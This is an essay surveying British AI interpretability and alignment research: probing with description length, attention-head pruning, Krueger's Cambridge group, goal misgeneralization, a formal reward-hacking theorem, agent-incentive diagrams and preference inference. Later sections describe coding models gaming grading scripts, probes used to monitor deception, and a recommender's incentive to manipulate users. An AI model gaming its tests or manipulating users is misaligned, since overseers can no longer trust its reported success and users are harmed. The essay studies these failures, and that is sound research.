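Researchers often train a probe to find out what a language model stores. A probe is a small classifier that receives the model's internal numbers for a word and predicts a property of the word, such as its part of speech. The model's own weights stay fixed. If the probe is accurate, researchers usually conclude that the model has encoded that property.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) explains that a probe's accuracy is poor evidence of what a network has learned, because a large enough probe can learn the task by itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang had tested for this with control tasks, which give each word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. The probe has to memorise these tags, and it can still be very accurate.

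The Edinburgh method measures how many bits it would take to send the correct tags to someone who already has the model's internal numbers. If sender and receiver share a probe, the cost is:

L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the model's numbers for word i, and p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the probe gives to the correct tag yᵢ. A tag with probability 0.5 takes one bit to send, and one with probability 0.99 takes about 0.014 bits. But the receiver doesn't already have the probe, so the total has to include the bits needed to send it.

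Voita and Titov calculate the total in two ways. The variational code adds the number of bits needed to describe the probe's weights, using the same kind of formula that Gal and Ghahramani used to justify dropout. In the online code, the sender transmits a small batch of tags, both sides train a probe on it, and they use that probe to compress the next, larger batch, so the weights are never sent. The total is small if the probe learns the pattern from a few examples.

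They tested ELMo, a language model from 2018. Its layer 0 represents each word without its context. The code lengths below are for the variational code, in thousands of bits.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

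Probes predict random tags more accurately than real parts of speech at layer 0, which wrongly suggests that the model encodes the random tags better. Code length ranks the two correctly. The variational method also removes units the probe doesn't need. The probe has two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. At layer 0 of the model, the method kept 33 and 49 of these units for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones. Voita and Titov repeated the test with ten probe designs. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

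In another experiment, the layers above layer 0 had random weights. A probe still identified parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the trained model. The difference in code length was clearer, at 273,000 bits with random weights and 209,000 for the trained model.

Code length measures how easily a probe can extract information, but the model may never use that information. A translation model could record whether each noun is plural but ignore this when choosing words. Researchers have to change the model to find out what it uses.

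### What attention heads do

Elena Voita and Titov had already made such changes in an earlier study of translation models, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019). The study was only partly British, since Titov and Rico Sennrich held posts at Edinburgh but Voita was then at the Russian company Yandex and the University of Amsterdam.

The models were transformers, which use attention heads to move information between words. Each token has a query, a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. A head combines them like this:

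Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)V

An attention head compares one token's query with every token's key, and softmax turns the results into weights. The output is the weighted average of the values. The length of a key is d. The encoder, which processes the original sentence, had six layers of eight heads, or 48 in total.

Voita and colleagues estimated how much each head contributed to the translation, then looked at what the important heads attended to. They found three roles:

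- Positional heads gave their largest weight to a neighbouring token in a fixed position at least 90% of the time.
- Syntactic heads linked words by grammar. In film subtitles, the best one picked out a verb's subject 77% of the time, compared with 45% for always choosing the most common relative position.
- One head in the first layer attended to rare words. In subtitles, it usually gave its largest weight to the least common word in the sentence.

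To find out whether the other heads mattered, they multiplied each head's output by a gate gᵢ and trained the model to close as many gates as possible. Training works by small adjustments, but the number of open gates changes in jumps. They therefore made each gate random and penalised the expected number that were open:

loss = translation error + λ Σ (1 − P(gᵢ = 0))

A larger λ closes more gates. The researchers started from a fully trained model and froze the decoder, which writes the translation, so that it couldn't learn to do the encoder's work.

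BLEU measures translation quality from 0 to 100 by how closely the wording matches a human translation. On a standard translation dataset, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the score by only 0.15 points from about 30. On subtitles, removing 44 lowered it by 0.25. Heads with a clear positional or syntactic role were the last to be removed. A model trained with very few heads from the start did worse than a pruned model of the same shape, so the extra heads seem to help during training.

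Pruning is better evidence than a picture of attention weights because it measures the effect of changing the model. But the remaining encoder weights kept adjusting as heads were removed, and some positional heads began to track grammar too. The experiment therefore shows that a few heads can be enough after retraining, but it doesn't prove that the other 38 did nothing in the original model. A label such as "syntactic" also describes only where a head takes information from, not what later layers do with it.

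Theorists are still trying to explain the result. In the simplified model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), some versions of attention need only about one head for each hidden feature of the data, and the other heads can be removed. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) also cites evidence that a head's effect depends on the context, so giving each head a single label may be too simple.

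Circuit analysis goes further by tracing what one part of a model passes to another. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), from Anthropic, is a well-known example. Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Dalloway" and later reaches "Mrs" again. An early attention head has already added information about the preceding word to "Dalloway". A later head, called the induction head, uses this information to find "Dalloway" and make it the likely next word.

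The early head resembles Voita's positional heads, but the Anthropic paper also explains what the head's output is used for. The paper cites Voita's 2019 study, so its authors knew the work, but the citation doesn't show that circuit analysis grew out of that study.

### Relevance to frontier models

Hardly any of this research was aimed at frontier models. Fong and Vedaldi, for example, had medical diagnosis and self-driving cars in mind. The networks studied were more relevant to frontier models. The one in the 2013 Oxford paper was slightly more accurate than the network that had made deep learning famous the year before, and Voita and colleagues studied the same type of network that GPT-3 used a year later, although theirs were much smaller.

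There is little evidence that this research was used beyond being cited. Both Oxford saliency papers are cited, for example, in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers could back up their claims. Simonyan and Zisserman later worked at DeepMind.

Recent work on large models uses some of the same tests but looks for different things. In 2025 Anthropic traced routes of computation through Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial language models. Its researchers first trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model, then checked some of the routes by suppressing or boosting features in the original, which is similar to closing the gate on an attention head. But they looked for features the model had learned for itself, whereas the Edinburgh and Cambridge researchers mostly chose theirs in advance, such as subjects of verbs or the colour of a wing. A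 general-purpose model would need a far longer list of concepts than the one used for birds.

Probes have changed less. Also in 2025, Apollo Research, a London safety organisation, trained simple probes to detect deception in Llama 3.3, a large open model from Meta. It judged them by how well they separated deceptive answers from honest ones, rather than by description length. That measure suits a monitor, which only has to detect deception accurately, but accurate detection doesn't establish that the model uses the same information to produce its deceptive answers.

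## David Krueger's alignment group at Cambridge

Most British researchers who worked on uncertainty, verification or interpretability were concerned with cars, aircraft or medical scans. David Krueger wrote in his Future of Life Institute profile, *David Krueger*, that he went into AI because he was worried about what advanced systems would do to society, and about human extinction in particular. He also wrote that technical research was unlikely to play a decisive part in preventing extinction.

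Krueger did his graduate work in Montréal and became an assistant professor at Cambridge in 2021. His first outside funding came from organisations that shared his concern about AI risk. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *David Krueger* records a $200,000 grant for computing equipment in February 2021. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, promised $250,000 over four years that April.

The group belonged to the Computational and Biological Learning Lab, in the engineering department. An undated University of Cambridge advertisement, *Research Assistant/Associate in Machine Learning (AI Alignment) (Fixed Term)*, offered a postdoc the chance to work with Krueger, Richard Turner and Adrian Weller. Early members included Lauro Langosco, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and Usman Anwar. Open Philanthropy gave Anwar a £5,000 grant to work with Krueger. According to its *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, Open Philanthropy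 chose eleven doctoral students worldwide in April 2022, of whom only Langosco and Anwar were at a British university. By the start of 2023 Krueger had seven doctoral students.

Krueger didn't give the group a common research plan. In an interview, *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia, Coordination and Testing Intuitions* (Trazzi, 2023), he called "agenda" a grandiose word for what people at his stage do. He had looked for talented people who understood machine learning, cared about the problem and would be pleasant to work with, and his idea was to "put them all together and just see what happens". The group's two best-known papers, both from 2022, fit this description. One reports experiments with video games and the other presents a theorem, and each had authors from outside Cambridge.

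### An agent that runs past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses the term goal misgeneralization for a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This differs from a failure in which the agent loses its skills, as when a car skids on snow. The paper calls the reward used in training the intended objective, R, and the reward the agent appears to pursue afterwards the behavioural objective, R′.

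For goal misgeneralization to happen, the training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn real skills, and some other objective must correlate with the intended one during training but diverge from it later. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn such a proxy when it is simpler than the intended objective or gives reward more often. They compare this to evolution, which selects for descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

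They tested the idea on modified versions of Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games that generate new levels automatically, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere the agent can reach | Ran to the end and generally ignored the coin |
| Maze, first version | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
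| Maze, second version | Yellow line, placed at random | Yellow gem and red line | Usually went to the gem |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In CoinRun, the coin is worth 10 points and nothing else earns any. The agent still avoided enemies and jumped over obstacles in the test, so it had kept those skills. Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it more.

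They also estimated how often an agent that ignored the coin would hit it by accident. Even the agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end hit it slightly more often than that, so they were not completely indifferent to it.

The agent's behaviour in the cheese maze was harder to correct. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right of the maze and enlarged the region in steps. Performance on fully random mazes improved, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

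In the second maze experiment, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem, which was the right colour, and a red line, which was the right shape. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which the line blocked its way to the gem.

In the keys and chests game, opening a chest uses up a key, and the agent is rewarded only for opening chests. When chests are plentiful, an agent that gathers every key it sees will do well. In the test, half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

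Langosco and colleagues also studied the CoinRun agent's critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation, and its actor, which chooses moves and learns from the critic's estimates. Across 950 images, the critic gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. A saliency map made with the 2013 Oxford method highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the critic gave its highest value just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials. So the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, and neither had learned to value the coin.

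The project came out of the AI Safety Camp, a volunteer programme that forms research teams of people who want to enter the field, rather than Krueger's group or any department's research plan. Jack Koch and Langosco each had the idea of demonstrating this failure, and Lee Sharkey thought of the CoinRun version. Krueger joined after they had put a first version of the paper online. He proposed the formal definition and the experiment with the growing region, and did much of the rewriting. The published paper lists Cambridge for Langosco and Krueger, Tübingen for Sharkey, Edinburgh for Jacob Pfau and DeepMind for Laurent Orseau, who joined too late for the conference to add him to its official author list. Koch gave no institution. Cambridge has the best claim to the work of any university.

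### Telling a goal from a habit

It is easy to say that the agent "wanted" to reach the corner. To make this precise, Langosco and colleagues borrowed a method from earlier work by Orseau. It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, which is the sequence of situations and actions in one run:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices d

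The agent mixture, p_agt(τ), is the probability of seeing the behaviour τ from something that pursues a goal, when the observer doesn't know which goal. The prior η(R) is how plausible each goal R was beforehand. The device mixture, p_dev(τ), is the probability of seeing the same behaviour from a mechanism that follows fixed but unknown rules. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, undergoes goal misgeneralization if, in the new environment, it earns low reward and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ).

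Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robot takes ten steps through a grid along one of the shortest routes to some square. At each step it could go in four directions, so a device the observer knows nothing about would take this path with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. If there are 50 possible goal squares and ten equally short routes to this one, the agent mixture gives the path a probability of 1/50 × 1/10, or 0.002. The goal explanation is then about 2,000 times more probable. A path that doubles back on itself isn't a shortest route to any square, so the comparison could favour the device.

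Orseau did this calculation in a small grid world, on four types of run. A smaller −log p means the explanation makes the run more probable.

| Type of run | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar maze, reaches the goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, goes to its old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, gets stuck | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
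| Anything moved, still reaches the goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method correctly separates the run that got stuck from the others. But the runs were constructed to fit their descriptions, and the only goals considered were single squares of the grid. Langosco and colleagues did not calculate the two mixtures for CoinRun or the other games. They accept that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and that choosing a sensible prior over goals is generally hard.

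### Is a goal more than a spurious correlation?

A sceptic could describe all of these results without mentioning goals. In training, the end of the level predicted the reward as well as the coin did, and the network relied on the wrong one. The image classifier that recognised chocolate sauce by the spoon made the same kind of mistake. The same fix also seems to work for both, since adding a few levels with the coin elsewhere is like adding photographs of sauce without spoons. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance and describe both as competent misgeneralization.

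I think the word does add something, but it adds more in some of the experiments than in others.

If a classifier relies on spoons, one can predict little more than that it will mislabel pictures of spoons. An agent that heads for the top right corner will find its way there through mazes it has never seen, so one can predict where it will end up without knowing the route. Langosco and colleagues argue that this competence also makes the mistake more serious, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a competent one with the wrong objective can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

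CoinRun, the most famous example, is the weakest evidence that the agent learned a goal. "Move right and jump over things" could equally be a goal or a habit, and which one it is under the formal definition depends on the priors. For any habit, it is possible to write a reward function that rewards only following that habit. If the prior over goals includes many such functions, the definition's two mixtures become hard to tell apart. The mazes are better evidence because reaching a corner of an unfamiliar maze requires different moves each time.

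The definition also requires that there be a correct behaviour in the new environment. In the second maze, training did not specify whether the agent should look for yellow things or for lines. A designer who wanted yellow things would call the same behaviour a success, so the failure there comes from the ambiguity of the training.

These results do not show that the networks contain an explicit goal or search for ways to achieve it. Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, in which a trained system runs its own optimisation process.

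### When two rewards disagree

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent scores badly on a correct reward. It differs from reward hacking, in which the agent scores well on a badly chosen reward, such as a car that drives laps of an empty car park.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can be sure that this won't happen. Joar Skalse was at Oxford, Nikolaus Howe in Montréal, and Krasheninnikov and Krueger at Cambridge. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under the true reward, and J₂(π) the total under the proxy, the reward the designer actually wrote. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which:

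J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, because a change that improves the proxy score could then make the true result worse. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a value, and the total is the sum of the values of the rooms the robot cleans.

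| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? | Where the rankings conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | Nowhere |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Proxy prefers the attic alone to the bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Nowhere |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

In the first row, it is safe to leave out one room but not two. Treating unequal rooms as equal is safe unless the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms together. Small differences in the rooms' values therefore determine whether a simplified reward is safe, and a designer may not know the true values.

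The policies so far either clean a room or don't. A stochastic policy can also clean it with some probability, which makes even the first row hackable. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, half the time, and another always cleans only the kitchen. Their proxy values are 0.5 and 0, but their true values are 0.5 and 1.

The paper's main theorem is that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A proxy that ranks every policy as the true reward does isn't a simplification, and a proxy that gives every policy the same value is useless.

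The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum. The reward for taking an action in a situation is multiplied by how often the policy is expected to take that action there, with later visits counting for less. Suppose two of these visit counts, x and y, can vary freely, the true reward is x + y, and the proxy is x. Raising x by 1 and lowering y by 2 raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the true reward by 1. A trade like this exists whenever the true reward's and the proxy's weights on the visit counts point in different directions and the policies allow small changes in every direction.

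Restricting attention to policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help, because that set still allows small changes in every direction. Restricting it to policies that are almost free of randomness doesn't help either. The result changes for a finite set of policies, such as all those with no randomness at all. Skalse and colleagues prove that, provided the policies in such a set don't all behave alike, every reward has at least one proxy that is useful, different and unhackable, though it may not be one that anyone would want.

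### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by other researchers in which optimising a flawed proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings.

Their definition also counts disagreements that hardly matter. If a dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change, then some policy has a terrible dishwashing score and enormous true value, which is enough to make the rewards hackable. A robot is unlikely to come across that policy while learning to wash dishes. They suggest that later work weight each disagreement by the chance that training will encounter it, and ignore those that make little difference to true value.

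In the University of Cambridge's *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?* (2023), Krueger summarises the paper as showing that arbitrarily small errors in a reward could make optimising it unsafe. This is true if "unsafe" means hackable, but errors that are small in every situation can cause only small losses. If the proxy is wrong by at most ε at each step and the discount factor is γ, a policy that scores better on the proxy can be worse on the true reward by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With an error of 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.99, that is 0.2, while a reward of 1 at every step would add up to 100. The danger comes from a proxy that is nearly right in familiar situations and badly wrong in others.

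In reward modelling, a network learns to predict which outputs people prefer, and its predictions then serve as the reward for training another model. OpenAI used this method to train ChatGPT. Skalse and colleagues conclude that rewards learned this way are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using them to train a system in a controlled setting and checking the system before release, and suggest limiting how hard training optimises the reward. Krueger nevertheless described reward modelling as one of the most promising approaches to alignment in the short term. The two views are compatible if developers do the checking, but Skalse and colleagues' theorem does not establish how much checking is enough.

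The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The paper contains no experiments with neural networks. Its contribution was an exact definition of a term that researchers had used loosely since at least 2016.

### The group's other work

A profile of Krueger by CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that now funds him, lists one other paper from before 2023, on a method called risk extrapolation. The method trains a model to make similar errors in several training environments, in the hope that it will rely on features that also work in a new one. Langosco and colleagues mention it as a possible remedy for the coin problem. The paper appeared in 2021, but Krueger's co-authors included his doctoral supervisor, Aaron Courville, and the work belongs more to Montréal than to Cambridge.

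Two later papers on the list show where the Cambridge group was heading. In the first, from 2023, Langosco, Krasheninnikov and Weller were among twenty authors who set out four characteristics that make algorithmic systems more agentic, meaning less under direct human control and more able to carry out their own plans. Krasheninnikov led the second, published in 2024, which studied whether language models learn to trust more reliable sources. By then the group was working with the same type of system as the leading companies, but at a smaller scale.

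### What became of the two ideas

The aims of both 2022 papers are relevant to frontier models, although neither paper studied such models. It is harder to tell whether anyone building frontier models used the papers, partly because the ideas were already moving between universities, companies and online forums before the papers came out.

The phrase "goal misgeneralization" came from Rohin Shah, who was working on the same problem at DeepMind. The first version of the CoinRun paper used the term "objective robustness failure". People outside universities had discussed related worries since at least 2016. The experiments added a demonstration that anyone could run and some evidence about how to prevent the failure.

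Krueger's own group continued to work on prevention. ERA Fellowship's *Our Fellows* lists Karim Abdel Sadek, an intern in the group, with a project on "regret-based" training. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets in a level and the most it could have got. An agent that runs past the coin has high regret in any level where the coin is elsewhere, so a program that picks high-regret levels would show it more of them. A small number of informative levels could then have more effect than in the original experiment. The method works only if the program can generate such levels.

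The term "reward hacking" has spread much further than the theorem. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites Skalse and colleagues when it defines the term, then separates cases with a flawed reward from those in which the agent exploits a bug in its environment, though it acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. The formal definition doesn't need this distinction, since it depends only on whether the two rewards rank behaviour differently.

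Programming has become an important setting for reward hacking. Developers commonly train a coding model by rewarding it when its program passes a set of automatic tests, which are a proxy for what the user wants, a working program. A model hacks the reward when it finds a way to make the grading script report success without solving the task. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes its examples as behaviours observed in language models during reinforcement learning.

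It gives the models five versions of their instructions. One asks them to hack whenever they can, and another tells them that passing the script is the only aim. A third describes the hacks without approving or condemning them. The last two forbid hacking, and one of these adds that only dangerously misaligned AIs would do it. The theorem compares rewards, so it doesn't cover these differences in wording. The reward could stay the same while the instructions change what the model has been told the hack means.

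This is good evidence that Krueger's group chose a problem that would matter for language models, but much weaker evidence that the group's mathematics changed how companies train them. *AI Finds A Way* cites the group for a definition, and no frontier developer is publicly known to have used the theorem to choose a reward.

### Krueger's departure

Krueger began working for the British government in 2023. Hogarth (2023), in *Frontier AI Taskforce*, a progress report published on 7 September, announced that Krueger would help the government's new taskforce plan its research before the AI summit that November. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, published on 5 February, thanked him for six months' work and said that Krueger was returning to academia and advocacy. Krueger and CIFAR both say he was one of the taskforce's research directors.

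Krueger left Cambridge later in 2024 for the University of Montréal. Mila, where he had trained, now lists him as a core academic member. In 2025 CIFAR appointed him to one of its AI chairs, and he founded Evitable, a non-profit that aims to inform and organise the public about the risks of AI. This is consistent with his long-held doubt that technical work would be enough.

Krueger's Cambridge post lasted about three years. In 2024, ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors* still described the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez as affiliated with the "Krueger AI Safety Lab" at Cambridge. But the group had formed around one assistant professor, and its name went with him when he left. Its students were on fixed-term fellowships and grants.

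## Joint work with the existential-risk centres

Krueger's group belonged to an engineering department, although CSER lists him as a research affiliate. The overlap was much larger at Oxford. Several of the university's best-known alignment papers had authors in both a department and FHI, so the departments' share of this work depends on how credit is divided.

### Rules for dividing credit

Four Oxford papers show the difficulty. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analysed which parts of the world an AI system has a reason to influence. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox, Everitt, Abate and Wooldridge, 2021) extended this work to several agents. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward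 Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) are about inferring what people want from what they do.

Credit for a paper could go to the first author's employer, the supervisor's institution or the funder. It could also be split equally among the authors, with each share divided among that author's affiliations. Papers rarely name a supervisor, so the table uses the last author, who is often the most senior.

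| Paper | First author | Last author | Funders named | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues | DeepMind, Oxford and Toronto (three equal first authors) | DeepMind | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence; a Canadian research council | DeepMind 67%, Oxford 20%, Toronto 13% |
| *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* | Oxford | Oxford | EPSRC | Oxford 80%, DeepMind 20% |
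| Armstrong and Mindermann | FHI and Toronto (equal) | Toronto | Alexander Tamas programme, Leverhulme Trust, MIRI | Toronto 50%, FHI 25%, MIRI 25% |
| Skalse and colleagues | Oxford computer science with FHI, and Melbourne (equal) | FAR AI, a non-profit | None | Oxford computer science 30%, FHI 10%, Berkeley, Melbourne and FAR AI 20% each |

The addresses printed on papers can be misleading. Mindermann gave a Toronto address but, according to a footnote, did the work at FHI. Skalse, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and Adam Gleave contributed to their paper while affiliated with a centre at Berkeley. Counting them under Berkeley raises its share from 20% to 80% and lowers Oxford's combined share from 40% to 20%.

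The first author can also change between versions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) was written at DeepMind. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) had a first author at Oxford. The 2021 paper combines the two.

Under the funder rule, a Cambridge centre gets some credit for *Agent Incentives*, although no author gave a Cambridge address. The rule also credits Hammond's paper to the ordinary research-council system, whereas the yearly review of alignment research listed it under FHI. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), the expanded version of Hammond's paper, acknowledges the same EPSRC studentships and a government fellowship for Wooldridge.

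Leech counts FHI separately, which avoids most of these problems but doesn't show what a department contributed to a joint paper. Knowing where the research question and methods came from helps to establish that.

### A recommender that changes its user

Suppose a company trains a system to choose posts that will get the most clicks. Everitt and colleagues represent this as a causal influence diagram, in which an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. One node is the system's decision and another is its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise. An arrow into the decision shows what the system knows when it chooses. No arrows leave the utility, and no path forms a loop.

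In words, the recommender's diagram looks like this:

- The user's original opinions affect the system's model of the user, which affects the posts it shows.
- The original opinions and the posts both affect the user's later opinions.
- The posts and the later opinions both affect clicks, which are the utility.

The agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if influencing X is a way of gaining utility. Let X_d be the value X would have if the agent made some decision d, and let o be what the agent observes. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, there is a d for which:

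E[U with X set to X_d | o] ≠ E[U | o]

On the left, the agent still takes its optimal action, and only X changes. The following click rates are invented.

| | User still calm | User now angry |
|---|---|---|
| Calm posts | 30% | 20% |
| Polarising posts | 25% | 60% |

Suppose calm posts keep the user calm and polarising posts make the user angry. The system gets a rate of 30% with calm posts and 60% with polarising ones, so it chooses polarising posts. If it showed those posts but the user kept the opinions that calm posts would have produced, the rate would be 25%, slightly lower than with calm posts. Polarising posts therefore raise the rate only by changing the user's opinions, which gives the system an incentive to control those opinions.

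Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows a control incentive over a variable X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. In this example, such a path runs from posts through the user's later opinions to clicks. The system might also benefit if the user's original opinions were different, but it can't change those, so it has no control incentive over them.

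The proposed remedy is to reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would make with their original opinions. Later opinions then don't affect the reward, so the system chooses calm posts, because 30% is more than 25%. The prediction must exclude the effect of earlier posts, which designers might achieve by training the model on posts offered one at a time.

This removes the incentive but not necessarily the harm. If the original user would click on 35% of polarising posts, the redesigned system will show those posts, and the user will become angry as a side effect. The analysis also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and it depends on someone drawing the arrows correctly. It covers a single decision, although that decision can be a choice of policy.

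The same paper applies a related test to fairness. A university wants to predict applicants' grades, and an applicant's race affects which school they attended. If the school helps to predict grades, the best predictor will respond to race even when race isn't one of its inputs. Removing the school from the inputs solves the problem in this example. Fairness was already a common subject in computing departments, so the mathematics also interested researchers who didn't care about advanced AI.

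Hammond and his co-authors studied cases such as two recommenders competing for one user, where each system's best choice depends on the other's. They used diagrams with several decision-makers to look for equilibria, in which no agent gains by changing only its own choice. Wooldridge's experience in the game theory of software agents was directly useful. A free Python library for the diagrams followed, with Fox as first author.

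### What behaviour can't reveal about preferences

Designers who can't write down what people want might use inverse reinforcement learning to have a system infer it from behaviour. Skalse and colleagues asked which reward functions such a system could not tell apart even with unlimited data.

One source of ambiguity is potential shaping. Choose any number Φ for each situation, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a:

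R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 5 in a park and 0 elsewhere. Entering the park adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward. Leaving one step later subtracts 5, which is 4.5 after discounting. The two cancel, so a commuter who crosses the park behaves the same under both rewards, and an observer can't tell whether she enjoys entering it.

A more serious ambiguity arises when an action has uncertain results, because only the average reward affects the choice. Suppose someone can walk to work, for a reward of 3, or take a bus that is late half the time.

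| | Bus on time | Bus late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Learned reward | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Both rewards favour the bus, so the error doesn't matter yet. If the person moves to a city where the bus is always late, the true reward favours walking, but the learned one still favours the bus. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the data don't distinguish between rewards like these, the average learned reward could be any number for any action whose consequences differ in the new environment. The result requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome, as these do. In an unchanged environment, most of the data sources they studied contain enough information to find the best behaviour.

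How much an observer can learn also depends on how people make mistakes. A common assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, is that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βA), where A compares the action's value with the best available and a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, someone who chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time values tea 1 unit more than coffee, and someone who chooses it 88% of the time values it 2 units more. Someone who always chose tea would reveal only that they preferred it, so mistakes give the observer more information, provided that the observer models them correctly.

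Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when the observer has the wrong model. Some errors are harmless. For example, an observer who assumes β is 1 when it is really 0.5 underestimates every difference by half but still ranks the options correctly. To determine which errors matter, Skalse and Abate worked out that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, the kind of redistribution in the bus example, and multiplication by a positive number.

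Skalse and Abate's later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), was less reassuring. It concluded that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

### When the mistakes are unknown too

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had considered an observer with no model of human mistakes at all. Such an observer has to infer both a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour. Any pair that produces the observed behaviour is a possible explanation. Suppose a woman smokes every day:

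| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Always does what is best for her | Smoking is good |
| Always does what is worst for her | Smoking is bad |
| Smokes whatever she wants | Nothing matters to her |
| Mostly sensible, but addicted | She would rather stop |

Watching her for longer doesn't help, because all of these explanations can fit everything she will ever do. The usual remedy in machine learning is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward. The explanations in the first three rows need little more than a record of her behaviour. The fourth also needs details about addiction and a judgement about which of her actions are mistakes. Even if an observer found the right explanation, reversing both the planner and the reward would give a second explanation of about the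 same length, with the opposite preferences.

They conclude that a system needs what they call normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that it can't learn these from observation alone. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally. The argument is partly informal. It assumes a reasonable programming language, and the claim that realistic explanations are longer than the absurd ones is a conjecture.

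Skalse and colleagues reach a milder conclusion than Armstrong and Mindermann because they assume the planner is known. The ambiguity they find is limited, and data from several environments can reduce it, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann find total ambiguity that new environments don't necessarily reduce. Skalse and Abate's papers fall between the two, since they treat the planner as known, but with slight errors.

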